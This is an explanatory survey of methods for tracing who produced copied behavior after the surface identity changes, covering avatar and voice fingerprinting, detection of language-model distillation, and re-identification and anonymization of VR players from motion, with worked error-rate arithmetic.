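# Tracing copied behavior after the face, voice or name has been changed

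## What it means to trace a copied behavior

Tracing a copied behavior means identifying the person or AI model that first produced it, after someone has replaced the features people would normally use to recognize the source. The behavior may be a way of moving the face, talking or answering questions. Researchers in video forensics, speaker recognition and machine learning all work on versions of this problem. They usually measure a habit, compare it with examples of known origin, and decide whether the match is close enough to name a source.

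Face reenactment software animates a photograph of one person with the movements of another, so an impostor can appear on a video call with a colleague's face. Voice conversion software keeps a speaker's words but changes the voice, so a fraudster can call a bank and sound like a customer. A company can also send many questions to a rival's large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, train its own model on the answers, and sell the result under a new name.

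The impostor and the fraudster are *drivers*, the people whose movements or speech control what others see and hear. The colleague and the bank customer are *targets*, the people whose appearance or voice the software presents in the driver's place. A source's *surface identity* is the set of features people normally recognize it by, such as a face, the sound of a voice, or a model's name and formatting habits. A *behavioral signature* is a regularity in how a source moves, speaks or writes that can remain when the surface identity changes. For example, the impostor may raise one eyebrow a little before the other, and the rival's model may tend to lay out proofs in a particular order.

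### Why the signature can survive

A copying tool must preserve some of the original behavior to be useful. An avatar must open its mouth when the driver speaks and smile when the driver smiles, so it reproduces the timing and size of the driver's movements. For speech, according to *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (Gerstner, 2026), a short sample of the target determines how the voice sounds, while the driver's recording determines the words and the manner of talking.

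Cai, Cai and Li (2022), in *Identifying Source Speakers for Voice Conversion based Spoofing Attacks*, give specific reasons why converted speech keeps traces of the source speaker. Conversion does not change sentence structure, word choice or personal turns of phrase. Many converters also rely on a network meant to separate what a speaker says from who the speaker is. The separation is imperfect, so some of the speaker's identity stays in the content and carries over into the new voice. Other converters are trained to keep the output close to the original sound pattern, which preserves more detail than the change of voice requires.

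For language models, the copying step is *distillation*, which means training one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which a developer collects prompts, records the teacher's answers, and adjusts an existing base model to make those answers more probable. The adjustment treats a correct step in an argument and a pet phrase alike, because both are words in the text to imitate.

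A copied behavior may not carry a usable signature. A designer can try to strip out the driver's manner and keep only the words, and a developer can rewrite the teacher's answers before training a model on them. A habit also helps identify a source only if other sources lack it. That condition is much harder to meet with two chatbots trained on similar text than with two human faces in motion.

### Synthetic, sourced, unauthorized

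Three claims need separate evidence, though people often treat them as one: that a piece of media is synthetic, that a particular person or model is its source, and that the copying was unauthorized.

A deepfake detector supports only the claim that something is synthetic. It looks for traces that the rendering software leaves in the picture, and *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues, 2026) points out that these traces are the same whoever drives the avatar. In the paper's scenario, the photograph is genuine and the software is authorized, but the driver lacks permission. Even a perfect deepfake detector would give the same result for the owner of the face and an impostor. Gerstner starts from the same problem in audio, where the listener may already know that the voice is synthetic and needs to know who is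 speaking through it. For images and video in general, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that a positive detection reveals little about source or intent, and that a negative one does not make the item authentic, since it may come from a generator unfamiliar to the detector.

Identifying the source of a copied behavior doesn't establish how it was copied. Forensic scientists make a similar distinction between source-level questions (whose blood is this?), activity-level questions (did the defendant hit the victim?) and offense-level questions (is the defendant guilty?). *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* adds that the two hypotheses being compared must be at the same level. *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions* gives the example of a knife found at the scene of a stabbing. The DNA on the handle is undisputedly yours,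 but it may be there because you shook hands with the person who used the knife.

When a student model shows a teacher's habits, it can be hard to tell how it acquired them. Its developer may have queried the teacher directly, trained the student on the outputs of a third model that had learned from the teacher, or collected the teacher's answers from public web pages. Rawat and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that candidate teachers may be distilled from one another.

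Whether copying was unauthorized depends on consent, contracts, licenses and law, which can't be determined by measuring behavior. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of extracting the abilities of its model Claude, but also calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method. Anthropic's complaint rests on its terms of service and regional access rules. Copyright may be a weaker ground. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* argues that distillation copies behavior rather than text, and that copyright does not protect systems or methods of operation. It cites *Lotus v. Borland*, in which a court held that a program's menu structure was an unprotected method of operation. A developer could therefore breach a contract without infringing a copyright, and the technical evidence would be the same either way.

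### Checking one suspect, or choosing among many

The US National Science & Technology Council's *Biometrics Glossary* (2006) defines its terms for fingerprints and irises, but the definitions also apply to avatars and models. *Verification* tests one claim by comparing a sample with the stored record of a single named source and accepting or rejecting the match. Checking whether the person whose face an avatar shows is also controlling it is verification, and so is checking whether a service runs the model it advertises.

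*Closed-set attribution* means choosing a source from a list on the assumption that the true source is on it. A closed-set method gives every candidate a similarity score and returns the candidate with the highest, so if it is given ten candidate models and a text from an eleventh, it will name one of the ten. *Open-set attribution* drops the assumption, so the method needs an option to name nobody, which is called *abstention*. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) observes that most earlier work on attributing text to models is closed-set and summarizes performance with a single score.

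A method that can abstain needs a rule for when the best match is good enough. The rule can require a minimum score, or require the best candidate to beat the runner-up by a set margin, as Rawat and colleagues do. Two kinds of false alarm are then possible. In the glossary's examples, the system raises an alarm on Frank when he is not in the database, or it correctly detects that John is in the database but identifies him as Steve. Stricter rules reduce both errors, but the method then more often names nobody when the true source is on the list.

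### Fingerprints, watermarks and access

A *fingerprint* is a signature that a source leaves without anyone planting it. A *watermark* is a signal that someone deliberately places in a model's outputs with a secret key, so that the key holder can test for it later. The owner has to add a watermark before the copying happens, whereas an investigator can look for a fingerprint in text that already exists. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating a fingerprint match as statistical evidence of similarity and reserving stronger guarantees, such as resistance to forgery, for tests that use a key.

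The literature does not consistently distinguish fingerprinting from watermarking. An owner can train a model to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt, and Liu and colleagues found one paper calling this "instructional fingerprinting" and another calling it "backdoor watermarking". They class it as watermarking because the owner adds the behavior on purpose. *Planted fingerprint* is a fair compromise where the older name is still in use.

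The methods an investigator can use depend on how much of the model they can see. With *white-box access*, the investigator has the model's weights, the numbers set during training. With *black-box access*, the investigator can send prompts and read answers, but can't see the weights or the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Grey-box access lies in between. Most outsiders who test a commercial service have only black-box access. One reason for such tests, given by Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) in *AdaptPrint*, is the suspicion that a service runs a model whose license forbids commercial use. These terms are also used loosely. Rawat and colleagues call their method black-box, although it reads the next-word probabilities.

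### Error rates, and what a flag is worth

Nearly every method of this kind produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a match. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that the test flags. The *detection rate*, or true-positive rate, is the share of real copies that it catches. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Two summary figures don't require choosing a threshold. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. Lower is better, and 50% is chance. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both are useful for comparing systems, but neither describes a system in operation. *IREX 10*, an evaluation of iris recognition by the US standards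 institute NIST, dropped equal error rates because they usually reflect thresholds far from those that real systems use.

In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 items, 20 are copies and 980 are not. The auditor can choose between a cautious test and a sensitive one.

| | Cautious test | Sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Copies flagged, out of 20 | 16 | 19 |
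| Innocent items flagged, out of 980 | about 1 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 94% | 28% |

The sensitive test misses 5% of copies and wrongly flags 5% of other items, so its equal error rate is only 5%, yet nearly three quarters of the items it flags in this audit are not copies. A laboratory could easily miss this problem because laboratories often test on sets in which half the items are copies. On such a set, the sensitive test would get 95% of items right and the cautious one about 90%, so the sensitive test would look better even though it is worse for this audit.

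The general formula, which *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* gives for detectors of synthetic images, is

share of flags that are right = (p × D) / (p × D + (1 − p) × F),

where p is the proportion of copies among the items examined, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. When p is small, the innocent items are so numerous that F dominates the result. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches for break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such software. The proportion p can matter as much as the test itself. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) runs the same arithmetic for a detector of AI-written essays with the same 95% and 5% rates: about 16% of its flags are right if one essay in a hundred is AI-written, and 95% are right if half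 are. An investigator who already has good reason to suspect one particular company is therefore in a much better position than one who screens every model on the market, even if both use the same test.

Many studies report a *p-value* instead of these rates or alongside them. In another invented case, an investigator has four candidate teachers and twenty test questions, and ranks the candidates on each question by how well the student's behavior fits them. If the ranking were random, each candidate would come first on about five questions, but the suspected candidate comes first on twelve. The p-value is the probability that a random ranking would put that candidate first on twelve or more questions, which here is about 0.0009.

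This p-value is calculated by assuming that the ranking is random, so it cannot also give the probability that the assumption is true. Reading it as a 99.9% chance that the suspect is the teacher is one of the common mistakes that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They add that a small p-value counts against the whole set of assumptions behind it without showing which one failed. The student may have learned from the suspect, but the two may also share training data, which alone could put the suspect first more often than chance would.

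Testing many suspects also raises the chance of a false match. An investigator who tests twenty innocent models and flags any with a p-value under 0.05 has about a 64% chance of flagging at least one, if the tests are independent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method. With twenty models, the smallest p-value is compared with 0.05 divided by 20, or 0.0025. If it passes, the next smallest is compared with 0.05 divided by 19, and so on until one fails. The p-value of 0.0009 in the invented case would pass the first limit, but a p-value of 0.01, which would look convincing for a single suspect, would not.

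## Recognizing who drives a synthetic face

Face reenactment software extracts the expression and head position from each frame of the driver's video and redraws the target's photograph to match. The result is a *self-reenactment* when the driver and the target are the same person, and a *cross-reenactment* when they are different people. An investigator checking whether an avatar's owner is controlling it has to tell these two apart, although both show the same face.

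Some video-calling systems use reenactment on every call to save bandwidth. The caller's device sends one portrait when the call starts, then only a short numerical code for the pose and expression in each frame. The receiver's device draws the face from the portrait and the code. An attacker can hijack the call by sending someone else's portrait at the start. Vahdati, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call this puppeteering in *Unmasking Puppeteers*, where they tested seven deepfake detectors on it. Across five generators and three sets of recordings, the detectors' AUC was only 0.50 to 0.68, since honest and hijacked calls both show synthetic faces.

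### Learning a signature from facial landmarks

In 2024, Prashnani, Nagano and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced the first method for recognizing who drives a synthetic face, a task they named avatar fingerprinting. *Avatar Fingerprinting for Authorized Use of Synthetic Talking-Head Videos* builds on experiments in which cognitive scientists put actors' facial movements onto an average head and found that viewers could still tell the actors apart.

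In each frame, the method finds 126 landmarks, which are fixed points on the face such as the corners of the mouth. Raw landmark positions would mostly describe the shape of the target's face, so the method uses the normalized distance between every pair of landmarks. This gives 7,875 numbers per frame, which the method joins across 71 successive frames, or two to three seconds of video. If a smile starts on the left side, some of these distances grow before others.

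The distances still depend partly on the target's proportions, and the training has to remove that dependence. The team trained a neural network to turn each clip into an *embedding*, a point in a space where similar clips should lie close together. They used *contrastive learning*, which adjusts the network until clips that belong together are close and clips that don't are far apart. What the network measures depends on which clips the researchers group together.

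Suppose Ana drives Ben's portrait. The training compares that clip with three groups of others:

- N is its total similarity to clips in which Ana drives any portrait, including her own. These clips show different faces, so appearance doesn't help the network bring them together.
- Q is its total similarity to clips in which other people drive Ben's portrait. These all show Ben, so appearance doesn't help the network push them apart.
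- R is its total similarity to Ana's own clips with the frames in random order. They contain all her expressions, but not the way she moves from one to the next.

The similarity of two clips is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between their embeddings. Each video contributes only its most similar clip to the total, because one matching expression is already some evidence of the same driver, and nobody makes the same expression all the time. The training then maximizes

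p = N / (N + Q + R)

by minimizing −log p, the *loss*. As an invented example with one clip in each group, let Ana's other clip be at distance 0.5, the other driver's clip at 1.5 and the shuffled clip at 1. The similarities are about 0.78, 0.11 and 0.37, so p is 0.62. If training moves the shuffled clip out to distance 2, its similarity falls to 0.02 and p rises to 0.86.

No existing collection had enough clips of this kind, so the team built one, NVFAIR. They recorded 46 volunteers in pairs on video calls, first answering questions such as "What is your favorite family holiday?" and then reciting short memorized passages. They added 91 actors from CREMA-D and 24 from RAVDESS, two public collections of emotional speech. For self-reenactments, they animated each person's neutral portrait with that person's own videos. For cross-reenactments, each of the 161 people drove every other person's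 portrait with eight randomly chosen videos. They rendered each video with three generators (Face-vid2vid, TPS and LIA), producing more than 650,000 synthetic videos.

The team tested on 35 people kept out of training. For each person, they compared clips of that person driving their own portrait, first with each other and then with clips of someone else driving it. The AUC was 0.87 on Face-vid2vid, 0.85 on TPS and 0.84 on LIA. Two older deepfake detectors that use personal habits of expression, adapted to the task, scored between 0.67 and 0.73. Most of the gain came from the choice of comparisons. On Face-vid2vid, landmark distances gave an AUC of 0.754 with an older method's loss, 0.850 with the new loss, and 0.868 with the new loss and the shuffled clips.

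### Subtracting successive frames

A landmark detector is a separate program that stays fixed during training. If it misses a slight twitch beside the eye, a network trained on its output cannot recover the twitch. In April 2026, Chapariniya and colleagues therefore dropped landmarks and trained a network directly on 64 successive grayscale frames, about 2.6 seconds of video.

The network turns each frame into a grid of numbers, its *features*, and the method subtracts each frame's features from the next frame's. Suppose the features at time t are approximately a sum, f(t) = a + m(t), where a is the target's appearance, which hardly changes during the clip, and m(t) is the movement. Then

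f(t+1) − f(t) = (a + m(t+1)) − (a + m(t)) = m(t+1) − m(t).

Subtraction removes appearance before the network makes any comparison, whereas in the landmark method the network has to learn from many examples to ignore it. This works only to the extent that the features are a sum of appearance and movement. If the same smile produces larger changes on a wide mouth, appearance multiplies the movement, and subtraction leaves some of the appearance in.

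On NVFAIR, with all three generators in training, the new method scored 0.877, against 0.853 for the landmark method, a small gain on a test with 35 people. The same network scored only 0.649 when it used the raw features without subtraction. Subtracting the images before the network processed them gave 0.861, so most of the benefit comes from subtraction itself, whether of images or features.

The result also depends on which network produces the features. Chapariniya and colleagues used one from earlier research on very small facial movements. When they replaced it with ResNet18, a general-purpose image network that made the whole system more than twenty times as large, subtracting features gave 0.547, close to chance. ResNet18's features mostly describe appearance and barely change from one frame to the next, so subtracting them leaves almost nothing.

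A platform will encounter generators that didn't exist when it trained its system, so both teams also trained their systems on one generator and tested them on the others.

| Trained on | Tested on | Landmark distances | Frame subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-vid2vid | TPS | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Face-vid2vid | LIA | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| TPS | Face-vid2vid | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| TPS | LIA | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| LIA | Face-vid2vid | 0.83 | 0.85 |
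| LIA | TPS | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Subtraction raises the average on unseen generators from 0.83 to 0.85 and does worse in only one of the six pairings. But all three generators are older than the diffusion models that now produce the most realistic video, and Chapariniya and colleagues leave diffusion generators to future work.

### The driver's movements or the driver's face?

These results show that the generated clips carry some information about the driver, but not yet that this information is the driver's way of moving. Every clip in a comparison shows the same target, so the target's appearance can't explain the scores. The driver's own appearance might, if the generator reproduces some of it.

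Some generators let the driver's identity leak into the synthetic face, a problem called *identity leakage*. Tan, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *FixTalk*, studied a fast generator in which the target's face drifted toward the driver's, including its shape. To find the cause, they replaced the intermediate results computed from the driver's image, one at a time, with the corresponding results from the target's image. Most of the leakage came from the layers that encode the driver's image, and the fourth layer alone was enough to cause it. The generator gets its description of movement from these layers, which also describe the driver's face. Tan and colleagues reduced the leakage by adding a component that extracts only the movement from the fourth layer. *VASA-1* (2024), a generator that animates faces from speech, was also trained with a penalty for changes of identity, which raised a score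 for how well the output keeps the target's identity from 0.72 to 0.80.

Vahdati and colleagues used the leak as a defense. The code that a video-calling system transmits should describe only pose and expression, but it also contains traces of the driver's anatomy, such as the distance between the eyes or the curve of the jaw. Comparing the code directly with the portrait fails because pose affects it more than identity does. Two people with their heads at the same angle often have more similar codes than one person smiling and then not smiling. The team therefore trained a small network to match the same person in different poses and to separate different people in the same pose, so that it could not rely on pose. It reached an average AUC of 0.97 on video from five generators, compared with 0.94 to 0.95 for the team's earlier method.

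That is good for security, but it is closer to face recognition than to recognizing behavior, because the system detects what remains of the driver's surface identity. The defense also depends on a defect that generator developers are trying to fix. If they succeed, the code will contain less anatomy to detect.

For the systems that use movement, the evidence is mixed but mostly favorable. Chapariniya and colleagues tested a version that processes only the middle frame of each clip, and it scored 0.610 overall and 0.685 on Face-vid2vid. A single frame contains no movement and shows the target's face, so a score above 0.5 means that something static about the driver remains, which could be leaked face shape or a habit such as holding the head at a tilt. The 0.877 with subtraction is much higher, and subtraction would also remove a leaked jaw shape that stayed constant through the clip, but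 not a leak that changes the size of the movements.

In *Is It Really You?*, Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Delgado-DeRobles and colleagues (2025) connected 109 landmarks into a mesh, trained a network on avatar videos, and tested it on the original recordings of people who were not in the training data. These recordings show each driver's real face, so a system that relied on facial geometry should do much better on them. The network did about as well on them as on avatars, with an AUC of up to 0.83 in both cases.

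The strongest evidence comes from *Leveraging Avatar Fingerprinting* (Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), which introduces AVAPrintDB, a benchmark of 66,069 videos of 109 people. The team rendered every pairing of driver and target with three recent generators. GAGAvatar builds the head from many small colored blobs in three dimensions, LivePortrait warps the photograph, and HunyuanPortrait uses a diffusion model. The team compared the mesh of landmarks with two systems built on DINOv2 and CLIP, which are large general-purpose networks for describing images, and with a combination that averages all three scores. The AUCs below are for the CREMA-D actors, averaged over the three generators.

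| System | Same generator in training and test | Different generator in test |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 0.879 | 0.850 |
| DINOv2 | 0.852 | 0.705 |
| CLIP | 0.853 | 0.733 |
| All three combined | 0.922 | 0.825 |

The three single systems look about equally good with a familiar generator. With an unfamiliar one, the landmark system loses three points and the two image-based systems lose 12 to 15, so the image-based systems must have relied partly on traces particular to each generator. The combination is best with a familiar generator but worse than landmarks alone with an unfamiliar one. It is hard to predict how frame subtraction would do here, because it starts from pixels, like the image-based systems, but removes the static content that they probably relied on.

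Movements can also reveal the driver's recording conditions. NVFAIR mixes actors in studios with volunteers at home on video calls, and in about 58% of the possible pairs of different people, the two come from different collections. A system could reject many impostors by detecting that the movements came from a studio actor, without recognizing anyone. Chapariniya and colleagues cite work by Sahadewa and colleagues, who found that fingerprinting systems exploit such shortcuts. AVAPrintDB removes this shortcut by testing each collection separately, and the landmark system still scored between 0.84 and 0.92 on CREMA-D, but only 0.75 to 0.77 on RAVDESS.

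The AVAPrintDB paper also reports large losses when systems train on one collection and are tested on the other, up to 22 points for landmarks. These losses probably overstate the problem, because RAVDESS is the harder test. On GAGAvatar videos of RAVDESS actors, the landmark system scored 0.77 whether it had trained on RAVDESS or on CREMA-D.

### Short clips, compression, imitation and smoothing

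Longer clips help. Prashnani and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.820 with 31 frames, 0.852 with 51 and 0.868 with 71. For Chapariniya and colleagues, it rose from 0.813 with 16 frames to 0.891 with 128. Part of that last gain may come from another shortcut. Their method pads short videos by repeating the final frame, and most CREMA-D videos have between 60 and 100 frames, so at 128 frames a frozen ending could reveal which collection the driver came from. The method based on leaked anatomy needs shorter clips. Its AUC rises from about 0.77 with 10 frames to about 0.97 with 40, then improves little.

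Compression did little harm in tests by Prashnani and colleagues, where the AUC was 0.868 with light compression, 0.859 with moderate compression and 0.849 with heavy compression. This makes sense for a method that uses the positions of facial landmarks, which remain visible in a poor picture. The result is weaker evidence about methods that depend on very small movements.

Deliberate imitation is a harder problem, and the closest published test doesn't really cover it because none of the speakers was trying to copy anyone. Prashnani and colleagues used the scripted recordings to check whether the system confuses people who say the same sentence, since their lips move alike. The AUC was 0.79 when the impostor spoke the same words as the genuine driver and 0.80 when the words differed, so the system doesn't depend much on what people say. A practiced impersonator who has studied the target's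 videos, or an attacker who edits the driving video with software, might fool the system more often. Chapariniya and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker could suppress or disturb the movements their method uses.

A generator can also destroy the signature by accident. In one of Prashnani and colleagues' examples, a driver squints and every avatar has its eyes shut. Pedrouzo-Rodriguez and colleagues saw GAGAvatar soften a frown. People who show little expression are also harder to recognize, whatever the generator.

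On CREMA-D, a landmark system trained and tested on videos from the diffusion generator HunyuanPortrait scored 0.835, the lowest of the three generators. The same trained system scored 0.874 on LivePortrait videos, which it had never encountered, so the training can't be the main problem. HunyuanPortrait's output probably contains less information about the driver, and AVAPrintDB suggests that smoothing may be the reason. An attacker who can choose the software could pick a generator of this kind.

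### Checking that the owner is driving

A company that hosts licensed avatars controls which generator is used. It could record each owner for a few minutes at registration, render the recording through that generator, and store the resulting embeddings. During later sessions, it would compare the live avatar's embeddings with the stored ones. When it adopted a new generator, it could render the old recordings again to avoid losing accuracy by comparing across generators.

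What the company should do with a mismatch depends on the error rates. AUC alone doesn't give these rates, but they can be estimated by assuming that the scores for owners and impostors form bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.877 then corresponds to an equal error rate of about 21%. If the company wrongly flags 1% of the owner's clips, it catches about a quarter of the impostor's. If an impostor is driving in one clip out of a thousand, only about 2% of the flags are correct. Under the same conditions, an AUC of 0.97 would let the company catch about 64% of the impostor's clips, and about 6% of the flags would be correct.

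A flag on one clip therefore justifies asking for a passcode but is far too weak to justify locking an account. Combining many clips should help, since a five-minute call contains more than a hundred clips of 64 frames. It won't help as much as a hundred independent tests would, because an owner who is tired or unusually calm will stay that way for the whole call.

The company should also measure the error rate for each owner at registration, because people differ a great deal. On LivePortrait videos of RAVDESS actors, the landmark system scored 0.82 for women and 0.71 for men. With only four women and four men, this is weak evidence of a difference between the sexes, but it suggests one average figure may hide large differences between individuals. For an owner whose movements are hard to recognize, a password or a security key would be a better safeguard.

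For live calls, the check on leaked anatomy is more practical if the service handles the transmitted codes. It compares the driver with the portrait sent at the start, so nobody has to register in advance, and it processes 75 frames per second on a single graphics card. Vahdati and colleagues found that digitally added glasses reduced its AUC only from 0.966 to 0.939. Strong head turns, poor lighting and motion blur impair the check more. It can't be used on an uploaded video, because the codes are gone by then, so the company would need the owner's stored movements instead.

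A mismatch suggests only that someone else is driving the avatar. The owner may have hired an actor, and the company would then have to register the actor's movements too. Software such as VASA-1 animates some avatars from recorded speech, without using a human driver's face. For those, the company would have to try to identify the driver from the voice, as Gerstner does.

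## Recognizing a person by movement when the body is replaced

In multiplayer virtual reality, an avatar hides each player's whole body but still moves when the player moves. An ordinary headset system measures the position and orientation of the headset and two hand controllers 60 to 144 times a second. The game sends these measurements to other players' devices, which use them to draw the avatar. Anyone who receives them can look for patterns of movement that could identify the player.

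### Identifying 55,541 players of one game

The largest early test is *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023). It used recordings of Beat Saber, a game in which players hold a virtual saber in each hand and slice blocks that fly toward them in time with music. Players upload a recording of their movements with each score they post to BeatLeader, a public leaderboard. The team obtained about 2.7 million of these recordings from 55,541 players in more than 40 countries. They trained and tested the system on separate playing sessions, so it couldn't identify players by where they stood in the room that day.

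For each block, the team analyzed the second before the cut and the second after it. Seven numbers describe each of the three devices at any moment, three for position and four for orientation. The team summarized each number over one second by its minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation, which gives 3 × 7 × 5 = 105 features for each second and 210 for both. Another 22 features describe the block and the cut, including the block's position and the speed of the saber. These 22 features let the classifier compare players doing the same thing.

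The classifier was LightGBM, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of players, and a single model for everyone would have needed nearly 4 terabytes, so the team divided the players into ten groups and trained one classifier on each. They then reshuffled the players into ten new groups and trained ten more. The true player usually scores high in both rounds, while a wrong candidate who scores high in one usually does not in the other. Five final classifiers separated players whom the first twenty had confused. Accuracy was 90.2% after the first round, 91.0% after the second and 94.3% with the final classifiers.

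Those figures use 100 seconds of movement, after training on five minutes per player. Shorter recordings also worked.

| Length of recording | Correct player identified, out of 55,541 |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48.5% |
| 10 seconds | 73.2% |
| 60 seconds | 92.8% |
| 100 seconds | 94.3% |

Random guessing would be right about 0.002% of the time. But this is closed-set attribution, so the error rate for strangers is unknown. The experiment also covers only one game, and 22 of the features are meaningful only in that game. According to *MoSign* (2026), a paper on authenticating anonymous avatars, identification works reliably within one application but only weakly across applications. A match between two Beat Saber accounts is therefore much better evidence than a match between a Beat Saber account and an avatar in a virtual meeting.

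### Height, reach and habit

An avatar can have any height, but the tracking data still reflects the player's own height. The two most useful features in the experiment were the headset's highest positions before and after a cut, which mostly reflect height. The next six mostly reflect arm length. Nair and colleagues estimate that these eight features supply about 12 bits of information, enough to distinguish about 4,000 people. Identifying one person among 55,541 takes nearly 16 bits, so these features alone would leave about 14 candidates for each player.

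The team also measured how much each kind of feature contributed to the classifier's decisions, using *information gain*, the reduction in uncertainty that a feature brings. Body measurements accounted for 22.9%, movement for 73.9% and the description of the block for 3.2%. These shares describe how one classifier used its data and don't show how accurate it would be with movement alone.

A second paper from the group, *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023), has more direct evidence. The researchers trained a neural network on the 500 players with the most recordings, using about 200 minutes from each. It identified the player from a 30-second clip 98.1% of the time. When they reduced its input to one number per frame, the rotation of the left hand, it was still right 84.2% of the time. That number does not measure height or reach, so the network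 must have relied mainly on how the player moved.

Practice seems to make players easier to recognize by their movement. In the larger experiment, the system identified players with 100 or more recordings over 99.5% of the time, but was much less accurate for players with five or fewer. Nair and colleagues suggest that experienced players develop a consistent style. Another possible reason is that their training samples came from more days and so covered more of their normal variation.

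### Attempts to hide the signature

*Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (2026) describes how an attacker can use movement to link a person's anonymous accounts. One early defense, MetaGuard, adds random noise to body measurements such as height and wingspan but does not change hand rotation. The motion-masking paper tested it on 1,000 players. A network trained on unprotected recordings identified 96.5% of the players without MetaGuard and 81.3% with it. When the network was trained on protected recordings instead, it learned to ignore the noisy measurements and identified 96.3%.

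Motion masking alters every measurement. The researchers first trained two networks to compare pairs of recordings:

- The action network decides whether two different players are playing the same level of the game. It was right 99.4% of the time.
- The user network decides whether recordings of two different levels come from the same player. It was right 92.8% of the time.

A third network then changes each recording, using 32 random numbers that stay the same for a whole session. It was trained to change the user network's description of the recording while keeping the action network's description the same. The player therefore has one false identity per session and a new one in the next. A fourth network removes the jitter that these changes introduce.

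Identification fell to 3.7% for a network trained on ordinary recordings and 0.1% for one trained on masked recordings. Two older identification systems did no better than 3.5%.

To test whether masking visibly changes movement, the researchers asked 182 people, most of them experienced Beat Saber players, to watch replays in sets of four and find the altered one. The viewers picked the masked replay only slightly more often than an unaltered one, and picked the replay altered by MetaGuard nearly three times as often as the masked one. In a simulation of 1,000 replays, masking changed the score by 0.7% on average and moved the saber's cut by about 6.5 centimeters relative to the center of the block. The researchers note that an error of this size may be intolerable in telemedicine or in operating equipment remotely. The study did not measure how it feels to play with masking switched on.

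A determined attacker might do better than the ones in this test, who did not run a player's unmasked recordings through the software many times, with different random numbers, and train on all the results. *MIRAGE* (Carr, Che and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this kind of preparation can matter a great deal. The study used the positions of 25 joints for 40 people filmed doing everyday actions. Its system adds a correction to the joints in each frame, calculated from the frames so far. A recognizer trained on ordinary recordings identified 75.4% of the original clips and only 10.4% of the altered ones. When the attacker ran known recordings through the system and trained a new recognizer on the output, it identified 43.4%, and the strongest attacker reached 49.3%. Random guessing would give 2.5%. These attacks may work partly because the system always alters the same recording in the same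 way, so an attacker can learn the alteration.

Many published defenses have not been tested against attackers who know about them. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on protecting motion data in virtual and augmented reality. Of these, 26 tested only attackers who didn't know about the protection, and five reported results for both kinds of attacker. The number of people to choose from ranged from 4 to 56,082, with a median of 61. This makes the accuracy figures hard to compare, since 50% is chance level with two candidates but far above chance with 55,000.

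### Who performed, and which recording?

Video tools can now apply a recorded performance to another character. *Everybody Dance Now* (Chan, Ginosar and colleagues, 2018) extracted a ballerina's pose from each frame of an online clip and generated images of a graduate student in the same poses. Newer tools don't need the two characters' skeletons to match. *Motion4Motion* (2026) transfers a dog's running to a lion by pairing points on the two bodies.

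Suppose Ana films herself dancing a routine on Monday and again on Tuesday, and Ben films himself dancing the same routine. Later, an advertisement shows a cartoon fox dancing it. To show that she was the performer, Ana needs to find habits in the fox's movement that appear in both of her recordings but not in Ben's. To show that the advertiser copied Monday's recording, she needs to find details that match Monday's recording but not Tuesday's, such as a turn that came slightly late. Matching steps alone can't prove either claim, because Ben danced them too.

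Animators put a movement on a new body by *retargeting* it, which means refitting it to another skeleton. In the simplest form, a skeleton is a set of fixed bone lengths and the movement is a list of joint angles for each frame, so retargeting replaces the lengths and keeps the angles. If Ana's straight arm is 60 cm long and points 30° above the horizontal, her hand is 60 × sin 30° = 30 cm above her shoulder. If the fox's arm is 40 cm long, its hand is only 20 cm above its shoulder, but the angle in that frame is still 30°. Real software may change some angles, for example to keep the character's feet on the floor. Carr, Xu and Lu (2024), in *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization*, used retargeting to protect privacy, since it replaces a person's proportions with those of a dummy skeleton. Timing can also survive when no skeleton is used. TPS, one of the generators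 from the tests on faces, produces exactly as many frames as the driving video, according to *Personality Perception in Human Videos Altered by Motion Transfer Networks* (2024).

### Finding the performer after the transfer

The *MIRAGE* experiments include three retargeting methods, all trained networks, and directly test whether the performer remains identifiable. The first two columns of figures show how many clips the recognizers matched to the right person out of 40. The last column shows how many clips a retrained action recognizer labeled correctly.

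| Treatment | Identified, ordinary recognizer | Identified, retrained recognizer | Action recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 75.4% | 89.1% |
| DMR | 14.2% | 38.1% | 43.1% |
| PMR | 7.3% | 24.2% | 19.9% |
| DisentangledTMR | 22.1% | 12.2% | 55.4% |

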